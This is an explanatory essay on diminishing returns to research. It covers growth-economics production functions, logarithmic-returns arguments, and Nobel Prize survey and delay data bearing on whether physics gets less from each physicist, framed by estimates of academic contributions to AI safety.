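# Diminishing returns to research in mature fields, and what they imply for estimates of academic productivity

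## What does it mean for research to have diminishing returns?

Research has diminishing returns when each further unit of effort adds less knowledge than the unit before it. Physics employs many more people than it did a century ago, and by some measures each of them adds less than a physicist did then. If so, how much should we expect from the academics who now work on AI safety (the attempt to make advanced AI systems safe) or related subjects?

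In 2020, Gavin Leech estimated how much academics contribute to AI safety. He named falling returns in physics as a reason a reader might discount his result. People use "falling returns" to mean several different things, so whether that discount is fair depends first on which meaning is intended.

Research input is what a field puts into research in a given period, measured in researchers, working time or money. Research productivity is the progress made in that period divided by the input. This ratio has no meaning without a measure of progress, and different measures may give opposite trends for the same history, as when one counts discoveries and another tracks the percentage increase in some quantity. The average return is total progress divided by total input, while the marginal return is the progress that one more unit of input would add. A mature field is one with a large stock of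 settled results and a long history of research input. Physics is the standard example.

### Three claims that sound alike

Diminishing returns in a science could mean that its progress is slowing, that its progress per researcher is falling, or that one more researcher would add little. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a field with 100 researchers makes 10 discoveries in a decade. Fifty years later, it has 2,000 researchers and makes 40 discoveries in a decade. Progress has quadrupled, but progress per researcher has fallen from 0.1 discoveries to 0.02, a fifth of what it was. So research productivity can fall steeply in a field that is advancing faster than ever, if the number of researchers grows faster still. The essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* uses a reductio against confusing falling productivity with slowing progress. People tend to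 make the easiest discoveries first, so if the growing difficulty of ideas were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easiest discoveries still to make. Progress instead became faster after them, because people also became more numerous and better at finding things.

How much one more researcher would add is a separate question from how research productivity has changed over time. If 500 physicists share one particle accelerator and get as many results per head as they did twenty years ago, their research productivity is constant. A 501st physicist may still add almost nothing, because the accelerator runs for the same number of hours. Conversely, a field may get far less from each researcher than it did in 1920, while a new recruit adds as much as each current researcher.

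Long historical records of research inputs and outputs mostly show average progress per researcher. A funder deciding whether to add one more post needs to know the marginal return, which is the extra progress that post would produce. Estimating that from the historical record requires some theory.

### The knowledge production function

Economists who study growth have a formula for this, a knowledge production function, which gives the rate of progress from research input and the stock of existing knowledge. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that became a 2020 article in the *American Economic Review*, use a version that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Written out in full it is:

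growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge. In economics A is usually total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital), but it can also be the yield of a crop or the number of transistors on a chip. The growth rate is proportional, such as 2% a year. S (for "scientists") is research input, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

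The crowding exponent, λ, governs how much progress in a period rises with the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for instance because two teams pursue the same result. The difficulty exponent, β, governs how fast proportional growth becomes harder as the stock of knowledge grows. Many models of economic growth set λ to 1 and β to 0, so a fixed number of researchers produces a constant percentage growth rate indefinitely, and doubling that number permanently doubles the rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this hypothesis and rejected it.

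Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is a little over 3 for the American economy as a whole. If β is 3 and λ is 1, doubling A cuts the factor A^(−3) to an eighth of its former value, so the field needs eight times as many researchers to keep the same growth rate. After another doubling, it needs 64 times as many as at the start. If crowding lowers λ to 0.5, the first doubling alone requires 64 times as many researchers, because 64 times the people have only eight times the effect.

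Steady growth in A therefore requires steady growth in S. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of S. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats this ratio as the central quantity to estimate. If λ is 1 and β is 3, a research workforce that expands by 3% a year sustains 1% annual growth in A. If the workforce stops expanding, knowledge still accumulates, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

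A fast fall in research productivity therefore doesn't prove that β is high. Research input may just be growing fast, which moves the field quickly along its curve. Bloom and colleagues give this explanation for semiconductors, where β is small but research productivity fell quickly.

If the stock of knowledge is held fixed, one more researcher adds about λ times the average researcher's output. Suppose λ is 0.5, so that progress in a period is S^0.5, the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred researchers produce 10 units, an average of 0.1 each, and one more raises the total by about 0.05, half the average. The ratio is the same at any size. Ten thousand researchers produce 100 units, an average of 0.01 each, and one more adds about 0.005. If λ were 0.75, the additional researcher would add about three quarters of the average.

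Bloom and colleagues nevertheless set λ to 1, for three reasons. They measure input as research spending divided by a wage, so a less talented recruit, who earns less, already counts for less. They expect less duplication when a field grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. And there is no agreement on the right value, which some economists have even thought might exceed 1. When they reran their numbers with λ at 0.75, research productivity fell about three quarters as fast as before and still fell nearly everywhere. The choice of λ therefore has little effect on whether a downward trend appears. It matters much more for estimating what the next researcher adds, because setting λ to 1 assumes that the marginal return equals the average return.

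There is some evidence that the marginal researcher contributes less than the average one. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu's warning that dividing by wages may not capture the full gap between marginal and average researchers.

The value of λ also affects how to interpret a historical decline in research productivity. If the number of researchers rises sixteenfold while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity falls to a sixteenth. If λ is 1, the whole decline comes from discoveries getting harder. If λ is 0.5, sixteen times as many researchers provide only four times the effective effort, so crowding accounts for a factor of four and difficulty for the other factor of four. A field could undo the crowding by shrinking to its old size, but discoveries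 would still be harder because the easy ones have already been made.

These estimates depend on measuring S and A, which often can't be done. In Erdil and colleagues' example of the efficiency of chess programs, the input could be the people who write the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base, so the choice of count changes the estimated returns. Such counts also leave out contributions from outside the field, such as better instruments or a result from a neighbouring discipline. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because it depended partly on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they saw no way to add up all the research behind it. AI safety will present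 the same difficulty, because much of the university work that might help has some other aim.

### Percentages and absolute gains

The left-hand side of the formula is a percentage, so measured research productivity can fall even when each researcher produces as much as before. Suppose a field has 1,000 settled results and 50 researchers add 100 a year. Knowledge then grows by 10% a year. Some decades later, the field has 10,000 results, and another 50 researchers, equally able and busy, also add 100 a year. Knowledge now grows by 1% a year. Each researcher still contributes two results a year, but research productivity, measured in percentages, has fallen by nine tenths.

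Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises A by a fixed percentage. They call this definition a convenience and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. In a brief comment on the paper for Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series, one writer accepts the result under that definition but asks why the definition should be the benchmark.

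In the production function with λ at 1, the absolute gain per researcher is α · A^(1−β). If β is exactly 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount, as in the example of the 50 researchers. If β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more in absolute terms than earlier researchers did, but research productivity in percentages still falls. Both measures fall only when β exceeds 1. For computer chips, β is below 1. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but a doubling now adds so many more transistors that the number added per researcher has risen enormously.

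There is at least a case for measuring income growth in percentages, since an extra thousand dollars means much more to a poor household than to a rich one. That argument doesn't apply to physics, and it isn't clear what 2% more physics would be. One can count discoveries, or ask physicists which ones mattered, but these are absolute measures. If a field makes ten great discoveries every decade, the count per decade stays steady while the percentage growth declines. Erdil and colleagues suggest that the formula suits a measure of progress if one expects exponentially growing input to lead eventually to exponential growth in that measure. They say it may be unclear whether a given series, its logarithm or its exponential fits that description. For a stock of scientific knowledge, it is very unclear. So a fall in the number of major discoveries per physicist and a fall in the percentage growth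 produced per researcher are separate findings, and converting one into the other requires an assumption about units.

### Logarithmic returns

Before economists took up the subject, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century, as Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth*. But Price argued that the number of high-quality scientists grows more slowly than the number of scientists, according to *Little science, big science revisited*, a later test of his claim on American physics departments. He also remarked on a relation between the size of an elite and the square root of the population, which the mailing-list note *Rousseau's law* connects with a much older saying attributed to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Under a square-root rule, a hundred times as many scientists would include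 only ten times as many of the first rank.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher went further in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978), arguing that progress rises with the logarithm of resources. According to Cotton-Barratt's essay on Rescher's law, he inferred this from his observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a roughly constant rate while the resources that go into science grow exponentially. On this view, every doubling of total resources brings the same number of first-rate discoveries, whether from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. A review of his later book *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise reports that the scientific enterprise grows exponentially while knowledge grows only linearly. It adds that progress looks slower still as one raises the standard for what counts.

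A constant rate of discovery alongside exponentially growing input is weaker evidence for logarithmic returns than it seems, because the same pattern would appear if the extra input made no difference and progress continued on its own (a λ of 0). Erdil and colleagues report that when they fit the production function to real data, there may be no measure of input that explains progress better than assuming λ is 0. Rescher's law would benefit from evidence other than the trend it is meant to explain.

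Owen Cotton-Barratt made an argument of this kind while writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, before he knew of Rescher's work. He considers a single problem, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, and assumes that it has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D produces nothing. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten, and a natural way to model this ignorance is to treat every order of magnitude within some wide range as equally likely. If the solution could plausibly take as little as x resources or as much as y, the chance of having solved the problem after spending z is log(z/x) / log(y/x).

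For example, let x be 10 researcher-years and y be 100,000. The range covers four factors of ten, and the solution has a 25% chance of falling in each. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 therefore adds a 25% chance of success for 90 years of work, while adding another 25% by going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000 years. Judged at the outset, the chance that the zth researcher-year brings the solution is proportional to 1/z, so the 10,000th year is a hundredth as likely to bring it as the 100th.

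If people have spent z and the problem is still unsolved, they can rule out every difficulty below z, so the chance of success from the next unit becomes 1/(z · (ln y − ln z)). In the example, the next year's chance then falls from about 0.14% after 100 years of work to about 0.004% after 10,000, a drop by a factor of 33 instead of 100. The drop is smaller because the remaining possible difficulties span only a factor of ten, which depends on there being an upper bound y. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound, and there the chance is exactly proportional to 1/z.

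Cotton-Barratt argues that actual progress across a whole field should follow the same curve as expected progress on one problem. He assumes that a field contains many problems whose difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are not systematically more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others. Suppose twenty problems take about one researcher-year each, twenty take about ten and twenty take about a hundred. Solving the first batch takes 20 researcher-years, the second 200 and the third 2,000, but each batch yields about the same benefit. Total benefit therefore grows logarithmically with effort solely because the easier problems are solved first, without any decline in researchers' ability or organisation.

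Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt therefore compares two fields. In one, researchers always choose the problem with the most benefit relative to the resources it needs. In the other, they have no idea which problems are better and work on all of them in parallel. Returns are roughly logarithmic in both fields, though the second fits the curve somewhat less closely. In one of his spreadsheet models, with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return falls by a factor of 1.4 as total input rises from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas a logarithm would give a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. He is inclined to attribute the gap to the model, in which the field runs out of problems, since real fields tend to open up more questions as they grow.

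If a field's total progress is k · log R, where R is all the researcher-years so far and k is a constant, one more researcher-year adds about k/R. A field with 100 past researcher-years gains about k/100 from the next one, while a field with 10,000 gains about k/10,000, a hundredth as much. The average return stays well above the return from the next year. Counting from the first researcher-year, the older field has made about 9.2k of progress, or 0.00092k a year, so anyone who judged the next year of work by that average would overrate it about ninefold.

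The hundredth holds only if k, the value of a given proportional increase in a field's total effort, is the same in both fields. If each doubling of effort brought a hundred times as much benefit in the old field, extra work there would be worth as much as in the young one. Cotton-Barratt shows how one might estimate such a constant from a field's record. Suppose that investment in medical research rises by 3% a year and that the research lengthens healthy life by six months a decade. Then each 3% increase in total resources is worth about 0.6 months, and a doubling about 14 months. He uses the marginal value of research because the average would be the right guide only if work that nobody does now could never be done later. Usually someone does it later, so extra work today brings the result forward.

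The logarithm and the production function can describe the same curve. If λ is 1, A^β eventually rises in proportion to all past research, R, so the logarithm of A rises linearly with the logarithm of R. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage gain in A, so the logarithm of A is the number of ideas in their units. The number of ideas therefore grows with the logarithm of past research, and a higher β means fewer new ideas for each doubling of that research. When a growing number of researchers produces a steady flow of ideas, an economist who divides the ideas by the researchers will report a sharp fall in research productivity, whereas Rescher reported constant progress from the same kind of record.

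Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be above his curve early in a field's life and below it late. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's comparison of the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in nascent ones, though Cotton-Barratt doubts how well these counts track progress. Between the 100th researcher-year and the 10,000th, the progress from one more researcher-year falls to a tenth if total progress follows a square root, and to a hundredth if it follows a logarithm. A discount calculated from a mature field's curve could therefore be much too steep for a young field.

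## Does physics now get less from each physicist?

To answer this, we need measures of progress in physics and of research input that go back about a century. Most people who have tried to measure progress use the Nobel Prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences has awarded a physics prize in nearly every year since 1901, and each prize has a date and a stated reason. Counting prizes doesn't directly measure how much physicists have learned, but few other lists of important discoveries cover so long a period and come from a single body of judges.

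### How physicists rank the prize-winning discoveries

Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* quotes at length from an essay that Patrick Collison, a software entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist and computer scientist, published in *The Atlantic* in November 2018. They had asked scientists to compare pairs of prize-winning discoveries in their own field and choose the more important contribution to scientific understanding. A physicist might have to choose between the discovery of the neutron and that of the cosmic microwave background (the afterglow of the Big Bang). In all, 93 physicists from the world's top departments, according to the Shanghai university ranking, judged 1,370 pairs.

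Collison and Nielsen then grouped the discoveries by decade, using the year of the discovery, not the prize (Nanopolitan, 2018). They scored each decade by the probability that respondents prefer a random discovery from that decade to a random discovery from another one (Matt Clancy, *Science is getting harder*).

The first decade of the twentieth century scored badly. The Nobel committee was still working out what the prize was for and honoured, for example, a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. Physics then had what Collison and Nielsen call a golden age, from the 1910s through the 1930s, when physicists worked out quantum mechanics. Scores fell after that, except for a recovery in the 1960s, which Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* calls a good decade for particle physics. The ranking stops at the end of the 1980s because Collison and Nielsen thought later discoveries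 had won too few prizes for a good estimate.

Collison and Nielsen ran the same survey in chemistry and in physiology or medicine, and found no such decline. According to Clancy, scientists in both fields rated discoveries from the second half of the century above those from the first, with no clear trend within the second half. Collison and Nielsen concluded that scientists think the most important breakthroughs are arriving at a nearly constant rate, while the people and money going into science have grown enormously.

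Clancy argues that even a flat score is a bad sign when the number of scientists is growing, because the best discovery from a large pool should usually beat the best from a small one. Suppose one decade has ten times as many physicists as another, and every physicist has the same chance of making a discovery of any given size. The best discovery across both decades is then equally likely to come from any of these physicists, so it comes from the decade with more physicists ten times out of eleven. With three times as many physicists, it would be three times out of four. If the later decade wins only half the time despite having more physicists, the chance that any one researcher makes a great discovery has probably fallen, and in physics the later decades won less than half the time.

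The only published criticism of the survey's details found for this report is a hostile blog post, The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant*. By its account, Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists at 54 universities, so the 93 who replied were roughly 9% of those asked. The respondents received 20 pairs of discoveries each, 1,860 in total, but they skipped about a quarter of the pairs because they didn't know one or both discoveries. Another criticism in the post is that nobody retested the respondents to see whether they would give the same answers twice.

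Chance probably didn't produce the ranking. With 1,370 pairs spread over nine decades, each decade appears in about 300 comparisons, which gives a random error of around three percentage points on each score. The actual error is somewhat larger, because those 300 comparisons involve only ten or so discoveries. A low response rate would bias the ranking if the physicists who replied were unusually fond of old physics, and there is no evidence either way.

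Hindsight may have led physicists to favour older discoveries. Those who answered in 2018 had learned their subject from textbooks built on the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. They could also look back on more than eighty years of work that followed the discovery of the neutron, but only about thirty for a discovery from 1985. Some work takes decades to be recognised as important. Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for modelling the atmosphere in the 1960s (Scientific American, *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*), and a survey in 1980 would probably have ranked that work low. But chemists and medical researchers also judge with hindsight, and they preferred the later discoveries, which is perhaps the only reason I worry less about this bias. Hindsight could explain the whole decline in physics only if it were much stronger there than in other sciences. That is possible,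 since nearly all later physics uses the theories of the golden age, but nobody has shown it.

### Had only three discoveries since 1990 won a prize?

Collison and Nielsen also supported their ranking with the claim that "just three discoveries made since 1990" had won Nobel Prizes (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, 2018). They were discussing physics, and UnHerd (2018) repeated the number as a fact about the physics prize.

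The number is too low. physics.info's *People in Physics* lists laureates who had won by 2018 for at least five discoveries made after 1990. The table shows these five discoveries and two that have won since.

| Discovery | Year of discovery | Year of prize | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose-Einstein condensation in a gas (atoms cooled until they share one quantum state) | 1995 | 2001 | 6 |
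| Graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) | 2004 | 2010 | 6 |
| Accelerating expansion of the universe | 1998 | 2011 | 13 |
| Neutrino oscillations (neutrinos changing from one type to another) | 1998 | 2015 | 17 |
| Gravitational waves | 2015 | 2017 | 2 |
| A planet orbiting a Sun-like star | 1995 | 2019 | 24 |
| High-energy neutrinos from distant space | 2013 | 2026 | 13 |

One could add a sixth prize to the 2018 count, the 2006 prize for measurements of the cosmic microwave background, because the satellite team that made those measurements reported the faint ripples in the background in 1992.

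Five or six is still a small number. Jakob Schwichtenberg, a blogger who trained as a physicist, calculated from the Nobel website that the average delay between the work and the physics prize was about 14 years before 1990 and 26 years after. With a constant delay of 14 years, all fifteen prizes from 2004 to 2018 would have gone to discoveries from 1990 or later, and with a constant delay of 26 years, only the last three would have. The true count is closer to three than to fifteen. So Collison and Nielsen were wrong about the number but right that the committee had been skipping back to earlier work.

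A record of prizes will always undercount discoveries from recent decades, because it can include only those that won quickly. The 1990s have more prizewinning discoveries now than they did in 2018, so a survey that dropped the decade for lack of prizes could now include it.

### The growing delay

In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2014) plotted the delay between each laureate's prize-winning publication and the award against the year of the award. They found that the delay was growing faster than linearly and fitted an exponential curve. The fitted growth rate was 0.012 a year for physics, which doubles the delay in about 58 years and more than triples it in a century. The rate was 0.008 for both chemistry and medicine, which doubles the delay in about 87 years.

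They also counted how many prizes came soon after the discovery, and how many came late:

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | After more than 20 years, before 1940 | After more than 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Clancy found much the same with a different database, pooling the three sciences and counting papers instead of prizes. Before the 1970s, about 90% of prize-winning papers were less than twenty years old when the prize was awarded. By 2015, the share was close to 50%.

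Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues suggest that the longer delay in physics may reflect a falling frequency of groundbreaking discoveries. They accept that longer lives, changed careers and a larger number of scientists could all lengthen the delay. But they assume that these changes affect every science about equally, so the extra delay in physics must have some other cause. In a preprint of the same study, *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) made the claim more boldly and applied it to fundamental science in general.

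This argument depends on physics standing out from the other sciences, but it stands out less than the headline rates suggest. Within the stated margins of error, the rate for physics could be as low as 0.010 a year, and the rates for chemistry and medicine could be about that high. In the table, physics clearly differs from the other sciences only in its share of late prizes. Quick prizes became about four times rarer in physics but five times rarer in medicine, and since 1985 medicine has had the smallest share of them.

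The length of the delay also depends on which event counts as the discovery. Peter Higgs and François Englert won the Nobel Prize in 2013 for theoretical work from 1964, a delay of 49 years. But physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, only found the predicted particle in 2012, a year before the prize. Almost the whole delay came from the difficulty of the experiment. This suggests that results in particle physics have become harder to get, but not that the committee lacked good recent work to reward.

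The delay for the 2026 prize also depends on whether it is counted from the idea or the discovery. The prize went to Francis Halzen for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory, a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice fitted with light sensors. Halzen first presented the idea in 1988, according to ETV Bharat's *Nobel Prize In Physics 2026 Awarded To Francis Halzen For Discovering Neutrinos* (2026). Construction ran from 2004 to 2011, and within two years the detector had picked up 28 high-energy neutrinos from space, as NDTV's *Nobel Prize 2026* (2026) reports. Halzen's curriculum vitae, from IceCube (2026), dates the discovery papers to 2013. The prize therefore came 13 years after the discovery, which is about the average delay before 1990, and 38 years after the idea.

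The 2025 Nobel Prize in physics doesn't reverse the trend. It honoured experiments on quantum tunnelling in electric circuits from the mid-1980s, and the 2024 prize honoured work on neural networks from the same decade, so both came about forty years after the work. Schwichtenberg thinks the 2024 work had nothing to do with physics, and he takes the award as a sign that the committee is struggling to find enough physics to honour.

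### A shortage of discoveries, or a queue?

The astrophysicist Martin Rees interprets the delay in the opposite way. He told the science journalist John Horgan that it reflects "a growing backlog of potential winners" (*Science Is Running Out of Things to Discover*, 2014). He thinks that more people than ever are doing work as good as that of most earlier laureates, and that the committee can't keep up.

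The delay between a discovery and its prize can grow even when the rate of discovery is constant. Suppose physicists make fifteen prize-worthy discoveries every decade and the committee honours ten, always taking the oldest first. After forty years, twenty discoveries are waiting, so a new one will wait twenty years for its prize. If the rate of discovery were rising, the delay would grow even faster.

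The rules of the prize make a queue more likely, because the committee can honour at most three people and two discoveries a year. Charles Day (2018), in *In praise of prizes*, calls the limit of three arbitrary and unfair when four or more people deserve to win. The limit also fits badly with experiments involving hundreds of people, and Halzen's first response to his own prize was to hope it would bring credit to his collaborators. Schwichtenberg regards the limit as an advantage because it prevents inflation in the number of prizes. But it also prevents the number of prizes from showing growth in discoveries. If physicists made five times as many great discoveries as in the 1920s, the committee would still award one prize a year.

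Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues give two arguments against the backlog explanation. First, the Nobel committee still rewards some recent discoveries quickly, such as graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe. Second, if breakthroughs were as frequent as ever, there should be at least as many exceptional ones now as before, but the researchers don't see that many. Clancy also makes the first argument, citing the 2020 chemistry prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, awarded less than a decade after the main discoveries.

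The first reply is weak. A committee with a long queue would sensibly let an exceptional discovery skip ahead and use ordinary years to work through the rest, so we would expect a few quick prizes either way. The second reply is better, but it relies on the researchers' own impression of which recent advances are exceptional.

In physics, the delays alone are compatible with either a growing backlog or a shortage, but the survey favours a shortage. A growing backlog gives the committee more candidates for each prize and lets it be choosier, so the winning discoveries should be getting better, or at least no worse, whereas with a shortage they should be getting worse. Physicists said that they were getting worse, at least up to the 1980s.

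Rees could answer that the committee has become worse at choosing. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (Gingras and Wallace, 2008), a study of nominees and winners in physics and chemistry, offers some support for this. Physics World quotes their explanation that science has grown and split into so many specialities that, since at least the 1970s, it has been much harder to name an obvious winner for a whole discipline. If nobody can compare a result in optics with one in cosmology, the committee may miss the best work of a decade. The survey respondents also had to compare discoveries from unrelated specialities, so they faced the same difficulty.

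### Which physics?

Even Rees conceded to Horgan that there was "perhaps a lull in particle physics". Particle physics, the search for the basic constituents of matter and the forces between them, is what many people have in mind when they say physics has stalled. Its central theory, the Standard Model, reached its final form in the mid-1970s. Physicists have since proposed many theories that go beyond it, including string theory, without finding evidence for them.

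Other branches have done much better. None of the seven discoveries since 1990 in the table above came from a particle accelerator. Four are about planets, stars or the wider universe, and two, Bose-Einstein condensation and graphene, come from the physics of atoms and materials. Only neutrino oscillations belong to particle physics proper, and physicists found them by observing neutrinos from the Sun and the atmosphere.

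Over the whole century, though, the prize record covers these branches unevenly. Physics World mentions a complaint that the physics prizes were restricted to atomic and nuclear physics and left out most of astrophysics and geophysics. The historian Robert Friedman, whose book Physics Today reviews, describes scientists who missed a prize because the committee thought their field lay outside physics. Edwin Hubble, who showed in the 1920s that the universe contains other galaxies and that they are receding from us, never won the physics prize.

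The record leaves out much of physics, but correcting for this would probably make the later decades look worse by comparison. The list for the 1920s would have been even stronger if the early committees had counted astronomy as physics. Later committees had a wider field to choose from, which should have raised the scores of later decades, yet those scores fell.

The golden age was mainly one of atomic and quantum physics, which limits how far one can generalise from it. Progress per physicist may have collapsed in fundamental theory but not in astronomy, where better telescopes and detectors keep making new observations possible. Some of the apparent decline could also come from a change in what physicists work on. If more of them now work on materials or devices, where good work less often wins a Nobel Prize, the number of prizes per physicist will fall even if everyone is as productive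 as before.

### Counting the physicists

The data on the number of physicists are worse. Everyone agrees that there are many more than a century ago, but good counts are hard to find. A memoir quoted on the blog genius-entropy (2013) says in passing that the world had over ten thousand physicists shortly before I. I. Rabi's 1944 prize. This figure is a recollection and gives only a lower limit. A proper series would need the same counting method for 1920, 1950, 1980 and today, and a statement of whether it includes physicists in industry.

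Growth in the number of physicists can be estimated roughly from proxies. The essay *Is Science Slowing Down?* says that the number of people publishing astronomy papers has grown about tenfold in fifty years. It also says that the United States has about twelve times as many college graduates as in 1930, because the population is about 2.5 times as large and the share with a degree has risen fivefold. Clancy shows a chart for science as a whole in which the numbers of papers and authors grew at almost the same rate through the twentieth century, with about two papers per author throughout. UnHerd reports that science doctorates, publications and public funding in the United States have all risen greatly since the 1960s. None of these is a count of physicists, but together they make a tenfold increase over the century seem reasonable, and perhaps cautious.

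In a passage that UnHerd quotes, Collison and Nielsen illustrate the change with two discoveries. Ernest Rutherford announced the atomic nucleus in a single-author paper in 1911, while the two papers announcing the Higgs particle in 2012 had roughly a thousand authors each. Collison and Nielsen add that the average research team nearly quadrupled in size over the twentieth century.

The thousandfold difference in author numbers overstates how much more labour a discovery now takes. Rutherford relied on measurements that Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden made in his laboratory, though neither was an author of the paper. The physicists who signed the Higgs papers used the same detectors for hundreds of other studies, so only part of their working time went to the Higgs. The fourfold increase in average team size is a better guide to ordinary physics than this extreme case.

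### Bigger machines

Particle accelerators are another measure of input, and their growth is easy to see. They drive particles to high energies and smash them together or into a target, and making heavier new particles generally takes more energy. In *The Crisis of Government-Funded Science*, eldavojohn relays a remark by the physicist Maurice Goldhaber about two photographs. In one, Rutherford holds in his lap the apparatus he used to split the nucleus. In the other, the staff of a Berkeley laboratory sit, as Goldhaber put it, in the lap of their cyclotron, an early type of accelerator.

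By 1959, the world's most powerful accelerator was the Bevatron at Berkeley, which filled a large building. *Steven Weinberg on The Crisis of Big Science* (Simeon, 2012) reposts an article in which the physicist Steven Weinberg recalls that the Bevatron was designed to make antiprotons. It did, but it also produced hundreds of types of unstable particle that nobody had expected. The Bevatron gave each proton an energy of about 6 billion electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, in a circular tunnel about 17 miles long, now gives each proton nearly 7 trillion, over a thousand times as much. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (Giudice, 2011) calls the LHC probably the most complex and ambitious scientific project humanity has completed.

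Counting particles is a poor way to measure whether the return per machine has fallen. The Bevatron revealed hundreds of particles, and Weinberg says the flood of them at Berkeley left physicists confused about what "elementary" meant. The LHC's great success is a single particle, the Higgs, which theorists had predicted half a century before. But it completed the Standard Model, and many physicists would value it above any hundred of the earlier ones. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has still argued that the collider failed to deliver on its promise and that her colleagues should hold off asking for $10 billion or more to build a bigger one, Flam reports in *The Worst Experiment Is the One That Doesn't Happen*.

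Discoveries don't increase smoothly with energy either. Physicists may find nothing with a machine that falls just short of the energy needed to make a new particle, but find the particle within a few years using one just above it. This resembles Cotton-Barratt's single problem of unknown difficulty. If the next new particle requires far more energy than the LHC can provide, many years of work will produce few discoveries of this kind, however good the physicists are.

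Costs are harder to compare than energies, partly because they depend on how governments pay. The United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger machine than the LHC, and cancelled it in 1993. Weinberg, in an extract in Physics Today, says that its projected cost rose mainly because Congress never supplied enough money each year to keep to the planned schedule, which prolonged the work. In such a case, rising costs partly reflect bad budgeting. Even so, the next step now requires very large sums, and Edge's *Scientists Ought to Know Everything Scientifically Knowable* describes the remaining answers in particle theory as increasingly, even prohibitively, expensive.

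### Can anyone calculate the ratio?

Calculating research productivity in physics requires a measure of progress. The number of prizes is unsuitable because the prize rules fix it, so prizes per physicist fall as the field grows, whatever physicists achieve.

The survey scores can't be used either, because they rank discoveries without showing how many times better one is than another. If physicists prefer a discovery from the 1920s to one from the 1980s two times out of three, the earlier discoveries could be slightly better or a hundred times better.

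A hypothetical example shows how the answer depends on the discoveries that never win. Suppose that physicists made ten discoveries of a certain standard in the 1920s, and that ten times as many physicists were at work in the 1980s. If the 1980s physicists also made ten discoveries of that standard, productivity fell to a tenth of its earlier level. If Rees is right about the backlog and they made thirty, it fell to three tenths. They would have had to make a hundred to keep productivity from falling.

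The survey makes the higher numbers hard to believe. A committee choosing the best ten discoveries out of a hundred should have had a stronger list than one with only ten to choose from. But the physicists surveyed thought the list for the 1980s was weaker. Anyone who holds that productivity was constant has to suppose that hindsight badly misled the respondents or that the committee overlooked much of the best work.

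So physics probably does get fewer great discoveries from each physicist than it did between the wars. This evidence is compatible with a fall to anywhere from a third to a thirtieth of the earlier rate, and the fall has probably been much steeper in particle physics than in astronomy. The fall is in the average return, not necessarily the marginal one. The comparison also leaves out the thousands of smaller results that physicists publish every year.

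## Does the same pattern appear outside physics?

Physics has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can calculate its research productivity. Technology is easier to measure, because researchers can count the transistors on a chip or the bushels of corn from an acre. Bloom and colleagues used measures like these to estimate research productivity in computer chips, farming, medicine, individual companies and the American economy as a whole, and found that it was falling in almost every case.

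"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides a growth rate by the "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This is the number of people the money could have hired if it had all been spent on salaries.

Matt Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if half the money went on equipment and the industry employed only 500 people. If the industry's technology improved by 5% in each year, dividing growth by dollars instead would make research productivity seem to have fallen to a quarter of its 1950 level, only because wages had risen.

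### Moore's law, step by step

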